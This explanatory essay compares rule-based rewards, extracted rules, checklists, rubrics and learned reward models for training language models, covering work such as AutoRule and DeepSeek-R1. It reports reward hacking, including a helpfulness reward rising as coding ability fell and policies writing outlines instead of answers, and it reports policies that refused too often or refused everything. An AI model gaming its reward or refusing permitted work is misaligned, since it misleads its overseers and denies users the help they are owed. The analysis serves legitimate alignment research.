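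Fine-tuning on the ideal answers accounts for much of the improvement in the combined score, since a policy fine-tuned this way scored 92.3 without any rules in its reward. The rules mainly added the refusal style. They also corrected the human-feedback model's tendency to refuse too often, raising its combined score by about 8 points.

The method depends heavily on the language model that grades the propositions. For harmless requests, the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33 percent of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5 percent with the largest. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's judgments may magnify the model's biases. They also chose a task whose requirements are easy to state, and consider the method harder to apply to tasks like writing a good essay.

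### AutoRule

Writing such rules by hand takes time and expertise. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a language model extract them from preference data. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, 256 pairs of answers and asked it to explain why the preferred answer in each was better. It then turned each chain of reasoning into rules and merged those that overlapped. One of the resulting rules is that an answer should be concise and focus on the user's main question.

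During training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model marks each rule as met or unmet. The rules have equal weight, so the rule score is simply the share met. Leaving out the KL penalty,

total reward = learned score + 10 × (share of rules met) − 7.5

The rescaling puts the rules and the reward model on similar scales. With 20 rules, meeting one more would add 0.5 points instead of 0.05. Under GRPO, subtracting 7.5 makes no difference, because it lowers every answer's reward equally.

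Wang and Xiong trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy with AutoRule and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an LLM judge. Its length-adjusted win rate was 21.6 percent, compared with 15.1 to 16.8 percent for four policies trained with the same reward model but no rules.

But the extracted rules may not account for all of the improvement, because Wang and Xiong also told the verifier to mark a rule as met only if the answer was concise, and a length-adjusted win rate favors concise answers. They tested two reduced versions that lacked the rescaling, the demand for conciseness or both. These had win rates of only 14.5 and 16.5 percent, no better than the policies without rules.

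The AutoRule experiments also tested for reward hacking by training for two passes over the data instead of one. After step 52, two policies without rules began to do worse on prompts like those in training, while AutoRule's performance held steady. Another policy without rules, trained with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate, also held steady, which suggests that ordinary settings can prevent the decline. AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of that policy on AlpacaEval. Each of these measurements used only 128 examples, so the margin of error is about 7 points at a win rate of around 20 percent.

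### Replacing the reward model with a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) removes the learned reward model. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read several answers of different quality, wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

The same model graded each answer on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such grades to reduce noise. When a program could test an item, such as whether a text contained a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the model's grade, so each could offset the other's errors. In one example, a program accepted a garbled reply as Spanish, but the model gave it 0.

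The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better of two answers, then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on these choices. They did the same with two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether answers meet explicit requirements, and the last two test general helpfulness, with scores adjusted for style or length.

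| Training | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist is the only method that lowered no score, but the paper's title overstates its advantage. Skywork beat it on both tests of general helpfulness, and ArmoRM beat it on one. The checklist was best on tests of meeting stated requirements, which is also what checklists measure.

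The comparison with the judge is the most informative because the same language model graded with and without a checklist. Breaking the grading into separate questions raised the score on all five benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues found that the questions also need to fit the prompt. Policies trained on one list of equally weighted general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than policies trained on a separate rubric for each prompt.

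The checklist trailed both reward models most on RewardBench's safety category, where it predicted preferences correctly 71.4 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for each reward model. The researchers do not recommend checklists as a substitute for safety training.

This experiment also applied little optimization pressure. The policy learned from pairs of answers that the original model had written, so it could not keep searching for new answers that exploited the checklist. Even so, some early policies wrote an outline instead of an answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer be direct and relevant.

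Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end GPUs. But using 5 grades per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the improvement.

### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, a learned reward late

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained mainly with rule-based rewards. The first, R1-Zero, learned mathematics, programming and logic from two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for format. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models to counter this would have required more computation and complicated the process.

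R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and at answering general questions.

To address language mixing in the second model, R1, DeepSeek used another crude scorer, the share of words in the intended language, and added it directly to the reward. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people find the output easier to read.

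R1's training also included learned reward models for general requests. DeepSeek trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its DeepSeek-V3 model judged each pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. To avoid a length bias, they kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. They trained a second reward model on 106,000 labeled examples to recognize unsafe answers.

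DeepSeek used general prompts and learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. It kept rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts. DeepSeek found that longer training on the learned reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell.

That result shows how two scorers can conflict even when they never score the same answer. Rules can protect programming ability only while their effect on the policy is strong enough to offset the learned reward's effect from other prompts. Using the learned reward only at the end of training limits how far the policy can drift, much like early stopping. DeepSeek did not report comparing different cutoffs, so 400 steps may not be right for other models.

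### What laboratories reported in 2026

DeepSeek has since dropped this kind of reward model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using rules wherever they could check an answer and a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but uses rubrics and a generative reward model for the rest. The generative model writes out an evaluation instead of only producing a number.

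The policy itself serves as this generative reward model. DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time, so that its reasoning ability also improves its grading, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations. However, a policy that grades its own answers may overlook the kinds of errors it makes, and DeepSeek reports no comparison with a separate judge.

DeepSeek also now trains a specialist model for each domain, with prompts and rewards suited to that domain, then combines their abilities through distillation, in which a single model learns from the specialists' outputs. This replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning that mixed the domains. The process still uses crude scorers, in the form of a separate length penalty for each level of reasoning effort.

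Other developers also reward more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math developers combined a yes-or-no check with a reward model's score for the whole solution.

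Rubrics make it easier to mix programmed checks with a judge's verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a rubric can contain both, so a developer does not need separate stages for tasks that a program can check fully and tasks it can check only in part. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge grades long research reports with a rubric, scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

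These examples suggest that developers more often replace the single learned score than abandon learned judgment. A language model still grades responses against the rubric, and in most of these projects a language model also writes the rubric.

### The case for keeping a learned model

The simplest argument for keeping a learned reward model is that it can score an answer to any request. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made checkable. R1-Zero's weakness in writing and general questions illustrates the drawback of training only on what a program can check.

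A learned model can also reflect taste, because it learns from choices that people may not be able to explain with a rule. Skywork's advantage on general helpfulness fits this argument, though its benchmarks used LLM judges, which may share some of its preferences.

A learned reward model can penalize faults that nobody thought to write a rule against. The checklist policies could write outlines instead of answers because no item ruled that out. People comparing an outline with a real answer would probably have chosen the answer, and a reward model could have learned from their choices. A learned score also remains useful once all of a policy's answers meet every rule, when the rules can no longer be used to rank them.

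But a learned reward model reflects only the comparisons it was trained on. OpenAI's first human-feedback model was trained on too few examples of bad refusals, and the policy trained on it refused everything. Some annotators also preferred answers with an American suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Developers can often correct a known fault faster by writing a rule than by collecting new comparisons.

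Mu and colleagues therefore suggest using rules for some criteria and a learned reward model for others. In an essay, a rule could forbid slang while a model trained on human preferences scores coherence. The learned model contributes less when the rules cover more of the task. In OpenAI's safety experiments, where the rules described the desired response in detail, removing the helpfulness model from the safety prompts lowered the combined score by only 1.4 points.
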